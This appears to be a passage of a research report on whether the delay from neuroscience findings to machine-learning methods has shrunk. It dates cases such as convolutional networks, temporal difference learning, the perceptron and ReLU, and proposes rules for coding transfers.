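# Has the lag from neuroscience discovery to machine learning use been shrinking?

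## What the question asks and the background it needs

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data. Some of its methods came from research on the brain. The best-known case began around 1960, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in cats' visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, and found cells tuned to simple features such as lines. Convolutional networks, programs with a layered design similar to that of the visual cortex, became the dominant method in computer vision in 2012, half a century later. In a newer case, researchers in the 2010s addressed the problem that neural networks tend to forget one task when they learn another. They wrote algorithms that protect the connections on which the earlier task depends. One of these, elastic weight consolidation, drew on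 experiments on synapses (the junctions between neurons) in mice, and some of those experiments were only a few years old.

The lags of fifty years and a few years can't be compared directly, because the first runs until the method dominated its field and the second only until somebody published an algorithm. Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a network based on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings, in 1980, so the older case took about two decades at most if it is also measured to the first published algorithm. The newer case has an uncertain starting point as well. *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, discusses such algorithms alongside theoretical work on the molecular machinery inside synapses, and counting from that work would give a different lag.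 Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of whether the delay between brain research and its use in machine learning has become shorter.

### What neuroscience produces and what machine learning uses

Neuroscience produces recordings, anatomy and theories. Recordings show what neurons do while an animal sees, moves or learns. Hubel and Wiesel recorded one cell at a time. Experimenters can now record tens of thousands of neurons across several brain areas at once, according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop. Anatomy shows which cells connect to which, and researchers have mapped the complete wiring of the fruit fly's brain down to individual synapses. With optogenetics, experimenters can also use light to switch chosen types of cell on or off, and so test whether those cells cause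 a behaviour or are merely active during it.

Theories are proposals about what this activity computes. For example, according to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly stores single episodes while the neocortex slowly learns regularities across many episodes, and replay during sleep moves memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex. This would explain how an animal can learn something new from a single experience without overwriting what it already knows.

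A machine learning engineer needs something narrower, instructions that a computer can run. An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units joined by numerical weights, and it learns by changing those weights. Brain research can influence its architecture (which units connect to which), its learning rule (how the weights change after each example) or its training signal (the quantity that the network learns to predict or maximise, such as a correct label or a reward). For example, Hubel and Wiesel's work is relevant to architecture, and the idea that connections strengthen with use is a learning rule.

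Much of what neuroscience produces does not fit any of these slots without considerable translation. An artificial synapse is one number, whereas a hippocampal synapse contains a chemical network of hundreds of types of molecule, as Stanford HAI points out. Chance, Aimone and colleagues (2020), in *Crossing the Cleft*, describe a related mismatch: neuroscience is moving towards large, high-resolution data sets, while recent advances in AI often have more in common with psychology, which describes mental functions fairly abstractly. Somebody has to decide which biological details matter and which an engineer can drop. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, count this among the greatest challenges in building on brain research.

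### The usual route from a finding to practical use

An idea typically passes from finding to model to algorithm to practical use. The early history of neural networks shows each step. Physiologists knew that a neuron either fires or does not. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used this fact to model each neuron as a logic device that is on or off, and showed that a network of such devices can carry out simple calculations with true and false statements. Their model left out nearly everything else about nerve cells. The science historian Matthew Cobb, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, calls their framework "complete rubbish" as a description of how nervous systems work. It was still useful to engineers because they did not need it to be accurate.

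Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron read holes punched in a card and predicted whether the next hole would appear on the left or the right. It adjusted the weights of its connections according to whether its predictions were correct. Quanta Magazine traces this ability to learn to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that pathways in the brain grow stronger when the animal uses them. The perceptron came nine years after Hebb's theory and fifteen years after McCulloch and Pitts's work of 1943. These intervals suggest that brain research did not always take many decades to reach machine learning in the twentieth century.

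Practical use took much longer. Computers were too weak to run any but the simplest networks, and funding was scarce. Training deeper networks also required a way to work out which weights had caused an error. Backpropagation, the method that solved this, did not come directly from neuroscience. It became widely known through a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, but Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* puts the approach's breakthrough about 25 years later. Networks with dozens or hundreds of layers arrived only in the 2010s, after programmers had learned to run many calculations in parallel.

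The last and longest stretch of the route from discovery to use depended on chips and on a training method from outside brain research. If that stretch has become shorter since 2012, cheaper computing may be the whole explanation, and engineers may be no quicker to use findings about the brain than before.

### Transfer, lag and the three stages of use

A transfer is a case in which a finding or theory about the brain demonstrably shaped a machine learning method. Influence on other kinds of technology does not count. For example, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of an early computer cited only one work, the 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts. The lag was two years, but this is not a transfer because the report described a computer design rather than a learning method.

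Resemblance is not enough either, because engineers sometimes reach a brain-like solution on their own. In 1988 Richard Sutton published temporal difference learning, an algorithm that learns from errors in its own predictions of future reward. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal an error of this kind. Sutton may have drawn on older experiments on animal learning, but he could not have drawn on these later recordings. This is a case of reverse flow, in which an algorithm comes first and then helps to explain data from the brain. Zador and colleagues include the dopamine finding in their 2026 list of neuroscience results that engineers turned into algorithms, although they say in the same passage that Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto had worked out the signal independently.

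People who agree that a method came from neuroscience may still disagree about which finding it came from. Max pooling, a step in many convolutional networks, keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image. Stanford HAI credits it to the discovery of simple and complex cells in the visual cortex. The Transmitter credits it to lateral inhibition, the way active neurons suppress their neighbours. The two discoveries have different dates, so the lag for max pooling depends on which one is used.

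The lag is the number of years between the publication of the finding and a stated stage of its use in machine learning:

lag to a stage = year of that stage − year of the finding

There are three stages:

- First use is the first published machine learning algorithm that draws on the finding.
- Competitive use is the first result in which that algorithm matches or beats the best alternatives on an accepted test.
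- Default use is the point at which practitioners include the method as a matter of course.

A single finding can therefore have three lags, and they need not change together, so a claim that the lag has shrunk is unclear unless it specifies the stage. If researchers tried out new brain findings within a year or two but kept almost none of them, the lag to first use would be very short, while competitive use might never come. Two cases show signs of this pattern. In 2024 a team led by Srikanth Ramaswamy at Newcastle University reported in preliminary work that artificial neurons learn better when they fire at different rates, but this first use had not yet been shown to compete with the best alternatives. Chips that copy the brain's sparse electrical pulses have existed for years, yet Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had found a "killer application" that runs on them with the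 energy efficiency of biology.

### Why 2000 and 2012 are the dividing lines

The deep-learning era began in 2012, when a deep convolutional network won the ImageNet contest, a test of recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin. Before that, neural networks were a minority approach, and hardware was too limited for researchers to find out how useful a brain-inspired idea for them was. Afterwards neural networks became the standard tool, and a researcher could test a new component on a strong existing system in days or weeks. If the lag did shrink, the most natural place to look for the change is between these two periods.

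The year 2000 is a more arbitrary boundary, since nothing in particular happened then, but it is practical for two reasons. The perceptron, the first convolutional networks and temporal difference learning all appeared well before it, so these classic examples fall on the same side. Any finding published before 2000 has also had more than 25 years to reach machine learning, so a count of those that did can be fairly complete.

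The twelve years between the two lines are hard to assign to either period. An algorithm from 2005 might have been good but looked poor until faster chips arrived, so its lag to competitive use reflects both periods. Attention also spans both. It lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others, and it is central to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Zador and colleagues describe its link to attention in the brain as loose, and the work they cite for that link dates from 1998, 2010 and 2015. If a comparison has to assign attention to one period, the result will depend partly on which is chosen, so it is cleaner to keep the middle years separate.

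Measuring the trend also requires choosing whether to sort findings by date of discovery or date of use. Hubel and Wiesel's finding belongs to the early period but reached default use in the deep-learning era, so its fifty-year lag counts toward the early period if findings are sorted by discovery and toward the recent one if they are sorted by use. Sorting by discovery makes more sense if the aim is to learn how quickly the field absorbs new findings, but it limits how long the recent lags can be. A finding from 2012 is only fourteen years old in 2026, so no completed transfer of a finding from the deep-learning era can yet show a longer lag.

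### What depends on the answer

Brain-like AGI is artificial general intelligence that uses learning and reasoning principles similar to those of the human brain. The lag determines which research matters when forecasting its arrival. If findings typically take thirty years to reach competitive use, a brain-like system built in the next fifteen years would have to rest on findings already published, and even a great discovery next year would come too late to matter. If they take three years, most discoveries of the next decade count as well, and a surprising neuroscience result is a reason to revise the forecast at once. Some forecasts already include an estimate for part of this process. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, expects the step from a fully specified algorithm to a working system to add "only a couple years". Forecasters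 also need a separate estimate of the time from a finding to that algorithm.

### The possible answers

The lag may have shrunk, which would mean that recent findings reach a given stage sooner after discovery than findings from the 1950s to the 1990s did. There are reasons to expect this. Hassabis et al. (2017) wrote in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that they would consider any newly found computation that is critical to a cognitive function an excellent candidate for use in AI, and Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind, a laboratory that could act on this. Zador and colleagues argued in 2026 that new recording and mapping tools make it possible for the first time to extract specific algorithms from neural circuits. Both groups want more such research, and their statements describe what could happen without giving dates.

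Or the lag may be as long as ever. In 2022 Zador and colleagues observed that much of machine learning was still building on approaches inspired by decades-old findings, and that only a minority of researchers were bringing in newer ones. This is hard to reconcile with a general speed-up, although it would also fit a field that had largely stopped looking to the brain for ideas. Several of the same people wrote the more optimistic 2026 paper, so the two views don't come from opposing groups.

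A third possibility is that transfers happen, but the known cases are too few and too poorly dated to show a trend. Stanford HAI's list of past influences has about a dozen entries, and several, such as formal grammars and the statistical methods of psychological testing, come from linguistics or psychology. In a sample this small, changing the starting date of two or three cases could reverse the result.

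Finally, there may be too little transfer for the question to have an answer. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that AI researchers were only loosely inspired by the brain and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. According to The Transmitter, many of the developments behind AI's recent success moved away from neuroscience. About a decade earlier, recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves much as brain circuits do, had seemed the way forward for speech and language, but the field quickly changed direction. If Gershman is right, a forecaster should ask how often findings about the brain change machine learning at all, because the average delay for the few that did would be a poor guide to the next one.

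## Deciding what counts as a transfer and dating its two ends

The fifty-year lag between Hubel and Wiesel's recordings and the dominance of convolutional networks depends on which publication marks the discovery and which stage of use marks its adoption. Counting it as a transfer also requires evidence that the people who wrote the algorithm drew on the finding. Convolutional networks are a good case for working through these questions because the original papers are detailed and researchers still disagree about how much the brain contributed.

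### Which publication starts the clock

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded from several hundred cells in 24 lightly anaesthetised cats and studied 45 of the cells for two to nine hours each. They shone small spots of light into the cats' eyes to map each cell's receptive field, the area of the retina where light changes how often the cell fires. Light in some parts of a field increased firing, while light in neighbouring parts suppressed it. As a result, many cells responded best to a slit of light, or to a boundary between light and dark, at a particular angle and position. One cell fired strongly in response to a vertical slit and not at all to a horizontal one.

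In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel stressed how varied these fields were and declined to sort the cells into groups. They wrote that they were still studying some cells that did not fit the description. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), they divided 303 cells into 233 simple and 70 complex ones. Both kinds prefer a line or edge at one angle, but a simple cell needs it in exactly the right place, while a complex cell responds to it anywhere within a wider area. Hubel and Wiesel tentatively proposed that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions. They also speculated that a further stage of the same kind could help an animal recognise a shape wherever it falls on the retina.

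The starting date depends on which of these results the algorithm uses. It is 1959 if engineers borrowed only the idea of small detectors tuned to lines, and 1962 if they also borrowed the idea of a second stage that tolerates shifts in position. Gershman dates simple cells to the 1959 paper, but the distinction between simple and complex cells first appeared in the 1962 paper. Convolutional networks use both stages, so 1962 is the better date, with 1959 as a reasonable earliest date.

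This suggests a general rule that the lag should be measured from the earliest publication containing the specific part of the finding that the algorithm uses. Without such a rule, someone could lengthen almost any lag by starting from an earlier finding that this one built on, or shorten it by starting from the newest neuroscience paper cited in the algorithm's paper.

### Which stage of use stops the clock

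*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network with alternating layers of S-cells and C-cells, which Fukushima explicitly matched to Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. Each S-cell responds to one feature in a small patch of the image. Each C-cell responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in its neighbourhood does, so it keeps responding when the image shifts slightly and a neighbouring S-cell takes over. Fukushima stacked several pairs of layers so that later cells covered increasingly large parts of the image. After training on unlabelled patterns, a cell in the last layer responded to one whole pattern regardless of its position.

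Fukushima arranged the S-cells in sheets. All the cells in a sheet have the same incoming weights, and each cell applies them to a different patch. Without the inhibitory terms, the output of the S-cell at position n is roughly

u(n) = f(Σ a(v) × x(n + v))

Here x is the input, the sum runs over the positions v in the patch, a(v) is the weight at position v, and f sets negative totals to zero. The weights do not depend on n, so the network applies the same feature detector everywhere. Engineers call this weight sharing. The operation is a form of convolution, which gives convolutional networks their name.

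The neocognitron is the natural choice for first use, although its date is not entirely firm. Fukushima (2022), in *Neocognitron*, dates it to 1979, when he published preliminary reports. His earlier learning network, the cognitron of 1975, also has some claim to be the first use. According to Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight* (2021), the cognitron grew out of a model of the simple and complex cells in the cat's cortex. Choosing it would shorten the lag from the 1962 paper to thirteen years. However, the cognitron treated the same pattern in a new position as a different pattern, so it lacked the property for which the 1962 paper matters, which was first used in the neocognitron.

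Competitive use came with handwriting recognition. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network on digits from real US zip codes and some printed digits. It misclassified 3.4% of 2,707 test digits. When allowed to reject doubtful digits, it had to reject 9% of the handwritten ones to reduce the error rate to 1%. They judged that these results "appear to be at the state of the art". The 9% figure is somewhat optimistic because they tuned the rejection thresholds on the test digits, but the 3.4% error rate does not depend on those thresholds.

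A later algorithm should be able to mark the end of a transfer if it keeps the part that came from the brain, even if the rest has changed. Le Cun and colleagues' network kept the alternation in Fukushima's neocognitron between layers that detect features and layers that blur their position, and they remarked on the resemblance. But the neocognitron learned without labels, whereas Le Cun and colleagues used backpropagation and told the network the correct answer for each training digit. If changes like these ruled an algorithm out, almost no old finding would ever count as reaching competitive use, since engineers rarely leave the rest of a method unchanged for decades.

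Default use is harder to date because it depends on the task. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) reports that a cheque reader built around these networks went into commercial service in 1993 and was reading over 10% of US cheques by the late 1990s. Recognising objects in photographs took longer. In 2010 the paper's best network reached 65.5% accuracy on Caltech-101, a set of labelled photographs of objects, only on a par with a popular method that used hand-designed features. The ImageNet victory followed in 2012. Winning a contest demonstrates competitive use, and practitioners adopted the method by default over the next few years, so 2012 is a convention for dating default use in computer vision generally.

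With these dates the case gives six possible lags, in years:

| Finding dated to | First use (1980) | Competitive use (1989) | Default use (2012) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1959 | 21 | 30 | 53 |
| 1962 | 18 | 27 | 50 |

The choice of stage changes the lag by 32 years, compared with three years for the choice between the 1959 and 1962 starting papers. Using the same stage for every case therefore matters far more than the choice of starting paper.

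### Whether the recordings shaped the network

A citation is the easiest evidence of influence to check. Fukushima cited Hubel and Wiesel's papers of 1962 and 1965 and wrote that the vertebrate visual system had suggested the structure of his network, the neocognitron. Le Cun and colleagues did not cite Hubel and Wiesel in the digit paper, but they did mention the neocognitron. A search for citations therefore has to follow the chain through intermediate algorithms, or it will miss the link to neuroscience in papers like this one.

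Inventors' own accounts can fill such gaps. In 2010 LeCun, who helped build convolutional networks, wrote with colleagues that the idea behind them "is rooted in Hubel and Wiesel's classic 1962 work" and matched simple cells to the filtering layers and complex cells to the pooling layers. But this was 21 years after the digit paper, when the comparison with the visual cortex had already become a standard way to explain the method. An account from the time of the invention deserves more weight, and Fukushima's 1980 paper provides one.

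It is also worth asking whether each design feature had another possible source. Convolutional networks look less purely biological on this test:

- **Small patches.** LeCun and Bengio, in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, trace local receptive fields to the perceptron and describe that work as almost simultaneous with Hubel and Wiesel's discovery.
- **Shared weights.** Le Cun and colleagues credited a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. They reasoned that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others. Sharing also left their network with only 2,578 independent values to learn for 98,442 connections.
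- **Tolerance to shifts.** The alternation of detecting and blurring layers follows the 1962 scheme closely, by way of Fukushima. Le Cun and colleagues had an engineering reason for it too, since the exact position of a feature matters less in the higher layers.

The alternation of layers is therefore the best evidence of a transfer. It is also a fairly specific contribution, much more so than the general idea of a network of neurons.

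### How much credit neuroscience deserves

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, go much further and call neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI. In their 2022 preprint, they had written "important" instead of "essential". The change turns a claim that neuroscience speeds progress up into a claim that the progress would not have happened without it, or at least not for a long time.

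Their historical evidence is a series of examples: von Neumann's computer design, convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and, more loosely, attention. Yann LeCun is one of the paper's authors, so the convolutional example has first-hand support. But the paper is also an appeal for investment in NeuroAI, which gives its authors a reason to present the history favourably. Examples of influence also can't establish what engineers would have done without it. Le Cun and colleagues could justify each main feature of their digit reader on engineering grounds, which suggests that somebody might eventually have reached a similar design that way. However, they already knew about the neocognitron, so their work can't show whether engineering alone would have been enough. The example is better evidence that neuroscience was important than that it was essential.

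Gershman accepts that studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks, but argues that the networks contradicted those studies from the beginning. Weight sharing assumes that detectors at different positions are shifted copies of one another, which he calls shift invariance. But the cells Hubel and Wiesel studied varied in their response to each eye and in the layout and size of their receptive fields, which ranged from about 4 to 10 degrees of visual angle. He adds that a 1974 study found larger fields further from the centre of gaze. Weight sharing was still very useful in practice, which he sees as a benefit of departing from biology.

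The point about field size is even stronger than he makes it. Fukushima did not cite the 1974 study, but he did cite a 1962 paper in which Hubel and Wiesel had already noted that fields are smaller near the centre of gaze. The general variety among the cells is weaker evidence, because the neocognitron has many sheets of S-cells for different features, and only the cells within one sheet have to match. Forty-five cells of various types would look varied even if every type recurred across the whole visual field. Hubel and Wiesel described something close to such recurrence in 1962, with the cortex representing each small region over and over again, first for one angle and then for another. Weight sharing exaggerates this regularity but has some basis in biology.

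Fukushima had another biological reason for shared weights, which Gershman does not discuss. In fish and amphibians, nerve fibres from the retina can grow back to the optic tectum, a visual centre in the brain, after being cut. If half the tectum is missing, the fibres still form an orderly map of the whole retina, compressed into the remaining half. In 1980 Fukushima presented identical weights as a hypothesis, conceded that nobody knew whether it held for real synapses, and offered this regrowth as support. Four decades later he told Asian Scientist that the regrowth had inspired the shared connections.

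If that account is right, weight sharing, which Gershman presents as a break with biology, came partly from a different branch of biology. The review that Fukushima cited dates from 1974, so the lag to first use could be as short as six years, although the experiments behind the review were older. Weight sharing deserves a lower grade for influence than the alternation of layers because the evidence is weaker. Orderly regrowth does not require identical weights, and the explicit claim of inspiration comes from a late interview.

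None of these contradictions would disqualify Fukushima's model as a transfer, because an inaccurate or outdated theory can still shape an algorithm. Fukushima knew that his model simplified the brain. He mentioned direct connections from an earlier relay station to complex cells, which did not fit Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy, but he kept the hierarchy as an account of the main flow of information. Gershman's objection counts against the claim that convolutional networks work because they resemble the brain, but much less against the claim that brain research led Fukushima to his design.

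Gershman also argues, more broadly, that nobody can read a computational principle directly off recordings, because a researcher must already have some idea of what kind of structure to look for. Many influential ideas in neuroscience came from outside it. For example, information theory led to theories of efficient coding in the brain, and Fourier analysis led to models of how the visual system handles coarse and fine patterns. This is persuasive as an account of how theories arise. Fukushima, too, came to the physiology with a problem in mind, since existing character-reading machines failed when a character moved. But a researcher who needs a framework to interpret a finding may still learn something from it.

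Those examples also don't establish that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. Information theory and Fourier analysis came from mathematics and engineering, not AI research. Gershman names four standard cases of brain-inspired AI and examines two closely, which is enough to cast doubt on the simple story that neuroscience inspired AI, but not to show which direction was more common.

### Temporal difference learning and dopamine

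Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is the second case that Gershman examines. Temporal difference learning addresses the problem that a reward may come long after the events that predicted it. The program keeps an estimate V of the future reward it expects from each situation. After every step it computes an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

r is the reward just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A positive δ means things are going better than expected, so the program raises V for the situation it has just left. If a tone always precedes a drop of juice, the error at first occurs when the juice arrives. With practice, the prediction moves back to the tone, the juice no longer causes an error, and leaving the juice out produces a negative error.

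Dopamine neurons follow the same pattern. They fire at an unexpected reward and, after learning, at the signal that predicts it, and their firing falls below its usual rate when the predicted reward fails to arrive. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published this match in 1997, nine years after Sutton's algorithm, but the 2022 preprint by Zador and colleagues cites the 1997 paper among the inspirations for reinforcement learning. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* gives a more accurate order, tracing reinforcement learning to control theory and dynamic programming and treating the dopamine result as a later convergence. Anyone measuring the lag can catch this kind of mistake by checking that the finding is older than the algorithm.

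Older research on animals may still have contributed. Sutton and Barto wanted to explain classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, and they knew about neuroscience work such as Eric Kandel's studies of habituation. Gershman tests this influence by comparing two of their publications on conditioning, from 1981 and 1990. Both relied on largely the same experiments, but only the later one used temporal difference learning. Gershman argues that Sutton and Barto would probably have found the algorithm in 1981 if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration. Their understanding of the engineering problem changed between the two publications.

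The comparison is good evidence that the data were not sufficient, but it does not show that they contributed little, because a finding can guide a researcher for years before the mathematics is ready. A lag measures this kind of delay. If the delay counted against the data's influence, the eighteen years between Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper and the neocognitron would count against theirs too. Gershman concludes that animal learning inspired the algorithm "only in a fairly weak sense", which is reasonable given the evidence he gives.

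Conditioning experiments may not belong in the count, because most of them measured behaviour without observing the brain. The preprint by Zador and colleagues cites a 1972 work by the psychologist Robert Rescorla, which would give a lag of sixteen years to first use, and the much older experiments of Edward Thorndike, which would give more than seventy. Since a transfer requires a finding or theory about the brain, purely behavioural work should stay out of the main count. Anyone measuring the lag can list it separately to see whether including it would change the result.

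### Distributional reinforcement learning

A newer pair of results came in the same order. Ordinary temporal difference learning predicts the average future reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind published a method that learns the whole distribution, meaning the possible rewards and how likely each one is. One way to do this is to keep many predictors, some optimistic and some pessimistic.

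In 2020 Dabney and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons do something similar. They analysed recordings from single neurons in mice that received rewards of unpredictable size. If all the neurons shared one prediction, they should switch from reduced to increased firing at about the same size of reward. Instead, some switched at small rewards and others only at large ones. The researchers could use these differences to reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards the mice had experienced.

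Dopamine neurons might differ in this way for some other reason, so the interpretation is open to challenge. Either way, an experiment reported in 2020 could not have shaped an algorithm from 2017. Someone compiling a list of transfers could still carelessly pair the two and count the three-year gap as an unusually fast transfer.

Gershman suggests that when neuroscientists find evidence in the brain for an algorithm that engineers have already proposed, this is a clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. Such cases are therefore worth recording, but their intervals should be left out of any average of lags.

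### A rule for coding cases

Each entry pairs one method with one finding. Where a method draws on several findings, the entry uses the one with the best evidence and notes the alternatives, so that a single method does not count several times. It then records four dates:

- **Finding:** the earliest publication that contains the part of the finding used in the algorithm, with an outer limit if another date is defensible.
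- **First use:** the first full publication, with any preliminary reports in a note.
- **Competitive use:** the year and the task. A later algorithm qualifies if it keeps the borrowed part.
- **Default use:** the year for a named field, or the nearest datable event if adoption was gradual.

A stage that the method has not reached stays blank, and the entry remains on the list, since deleting it would bias the comparison. The entry also receives one of four grades for influence:

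- **Strong:** the algorithm's authors named the finding at the time, and a central design feature follows it more closely than any other documented source.
- **Loose:** the authors named the finding, then or later, but took only a general idea from it or had another adequate source for the feature.
- **None:** the method resembles the brain, but there is no evidence that its authors used the finding.
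- **Reverse:** the algorithm is older than the finding that it helped to explain.

Biological accuracy does not affect the grade. Under this rule the three cases come out as follows:

| Method and finding | Finding | First use | Competitive use | Default use | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks and cells in the visual cortex | 1962 (outer limit 1959) | 1980 | 1989, handwritten digits | 2012, computer vision | Strong |
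| Temporal difference learning and dopamine | 1997 | 1988 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Reverse |
| Distributional reinforcement learning and dopamine | 2020 | 2017 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Reverse |

Whether a case is strong or loose is sometimes a matter of judgement. A reader who gives more weight to the engineering reasons behind the 1989 network could call the convolutional case loose. It is safest to have two people grade each case separately, and then to calculate the trend both with only the strong cases and with all of them.

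## Transfers that reached machine learning before 2000

The perceptron of 1958 is the earliest learning machine with a documented source in brain research. It has two candidate sources, an experimental law about nerve impulses and a theory of how animals learn, and the lag differs greatly depending on which one it is measured from.

### All-or-none firing, Hebb and the perceptron

A nerve fibre produces an impulse only when a stimulus exceeds a threshold, and a stronger stimulus does not make the impulse larger. Physiologists including Keith Lucas, Edgar Adrian and Charles Sherrington gathered the evidence for this all-or-none law between 1900 and 1925, according to *(Physio)logical Circuits* (Abraham, 2002), a history of the McCulloch-Pitts model. No single paper marks the discovery, so this report uses 1925, the latest defensible date.

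McCulloch later recalled connecting this law with logic around 1929, but he lacked the mathematical training to develop the idea. In 1942 he met Pitts, a self-taught teenage logician, and they finished their paper within the year. In their model, a neuron fires when enough of its synapses are active at once. For example, a neuron that needs two active synapses computes the logical "and" of two input neurons if each supplies one synapse, because it fires only after both have fired. If each supplies two, it computes "or", because either input is enough.

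The opening sentence of *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) bases the whole method on the all-or-none law. The paper cites only logicians and mathematicians, so a search of its references would miss this link to physiology. It also assumes that the structure of the network never changes, so the model is not machine learning. The first learning algorithm to use all-or-none units was the perceptron, at least 33 years after the discovery of the all-or-none law.

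Hebb's theory is a better-documented source. Rosenblatt wrote in *The Perceptron* (1958) that he had based his theory on a position developed by Hebb, Friedrich Hayek, Albert Uttley and Ross Ashby. They held that the brain's connections are largely random at birth, and that activity then changes them so that similar stimuli come to excite the same cells. The perceptron has a layer of randomly wired units between its light-sensitive points and its responses. In the simplest version, a unit gains value whenever it is active, and its later impulses then count for more. In another version, active units gain at the expense of inactive ones, so the total stays constant. Rosenblatt attached the change to the sending unit, whereas Hebb had attached it to the pathway between cells, but in both theories use strengthens influence. The lag from Hebb's 1949 theory to the perceptron was nine years.

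Others trace the perceptron to statistics. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* presents it as an extension of Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis, a method for separating groups of measurements. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, describes early supervised networks as essentially variants of linear regression, which dates from the early 1800s. These comparisons are mathematically fair, but they don't establish where Rosenblatt got the idea, any more than a resemblance to the brain would. The influence of neuroscience on the perceptron is strong. Rosenblatt named Hebb in his own account at the time, and in Rosenblatt (1962) he still called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model".

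The perceptron's link to McCulloch and Pitts is weaker than many histories suggest. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning*, for example, lists them with Hebb as inspirations for the perceptron. But Rosenblatt argued that refining such logical models could never account for biological intelligence, and he used probability theory instead. He kept all-or-none units but noted that other versions could respond in proportion to the stimulus. Since each method gets one entry, this report uses Hebb's date for the perceptron, with the all-or-none law as the alternative source.

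### Inhibition in the eye and the rectified unit

A rectified unit outputs max(0, x), where x is its total input. This is the function f in the neocognitron's formula. A neuron's firing rate behaves somewhat like this, since it cannot fall below zero.

In *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements*, Fukushima (1969) built a network as a first step towards reading handwritten characters. He wrote that its design was suggested by biological systems, especially the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Physiologists had studied inhibition between neighbouring cells in the eye during the 1950s, and Hubel and Wiesel reported inhibitory zones in the cat's cortex in 1959. The lag to Fukushima's network is ten years if counted from 1959, and several years longer if counted from the earlier work on the eye.

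However, the 1969 network did not learn, so the rule that excludes the McCulloch-Pitts model must exclude it too. That moves first use to Fukushima's cognitron of 1975 and makes the lag sixteen years. Scantlebury, in *The Most ReLU-iable Activation Function?*, also dates the first use of the rectified unit to 1975. The Wikipedia article *Rectifier (neural networks)*, though, credited a 2000 paper by Richard Hahnloser and colleagues with introducing it to a dynamical network. Agarap's *Deep Learning using Rectified Linear Units (ReLU)* appeared in 2018, when the unit was already standard. It now carries a warning that recent papers often wrongly credit it with the invention.

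According to Scantlebury, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) surged in popularity after a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. In 2011 researchers showed that ReLU trained deep networks better than the smooth S-shaped functions then common, and by 2018 it was the most popular choice. The convention of using 2012 for computer vision therefore works as the date when ReLU became the default, although 2018 is the safer upper limit.

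Physiology may have influenced the rectifier unit a second time. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) defended the unit by arguing that real neurons are silent below a threshold and that only 1 to 4% are active at once. If those arguments persuaded engineers, the unit succeeded partly because of biology that Fukushima had not used, and the lag to default use should not be measured from 1959. But the unit is also very fast to compute, which could have been reason enough to adopt it. Physiology influenced Fukushima's use of the unit only loosely, because he credited the visual system for the design of the network as a whole, not for the response of each unit.

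### Redundancy reduction and independent component analysis

Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so the signals from neighbouring receptors in the eye are partly redundant. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the nervous system recodes its input to remove such redundancy. In the ideal case, called a factorised code, the value of one signal gives no information about the others:

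p(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂) × … × p(yₙ)

Independent component analysis, a method developed in the early 1990s, searches for a code of this kind. If several microphones record several people talking at once, each recording is a weighted mixture of the voices. The algorithm looks for weights that combine the recordings into outputs that are as independent of each other as possible. These outputs should be the separate voices.

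The lag to first use is about thirty years. The influence is loose. Stanford HAI credits Barlow's idea with inspiring the method, but only in a brief statement made decades later. Separating mixed signals was also a practical problem independently of Barlow's idea, and statistical independence is a natural way to solve it. Engineers and scientists use the method for particular jobs, but it never became a default part of machine learning.

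### The Hopfield network and the Boltzmann machine

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a theory of how a network of neurons could recover a whole memory from a fragment. Each unit i has a state sᵢ, and a symmetric connection of strength wᵢⱼ joins each pair of units. Leaving thresholds aside, the network as a whole has an energy:

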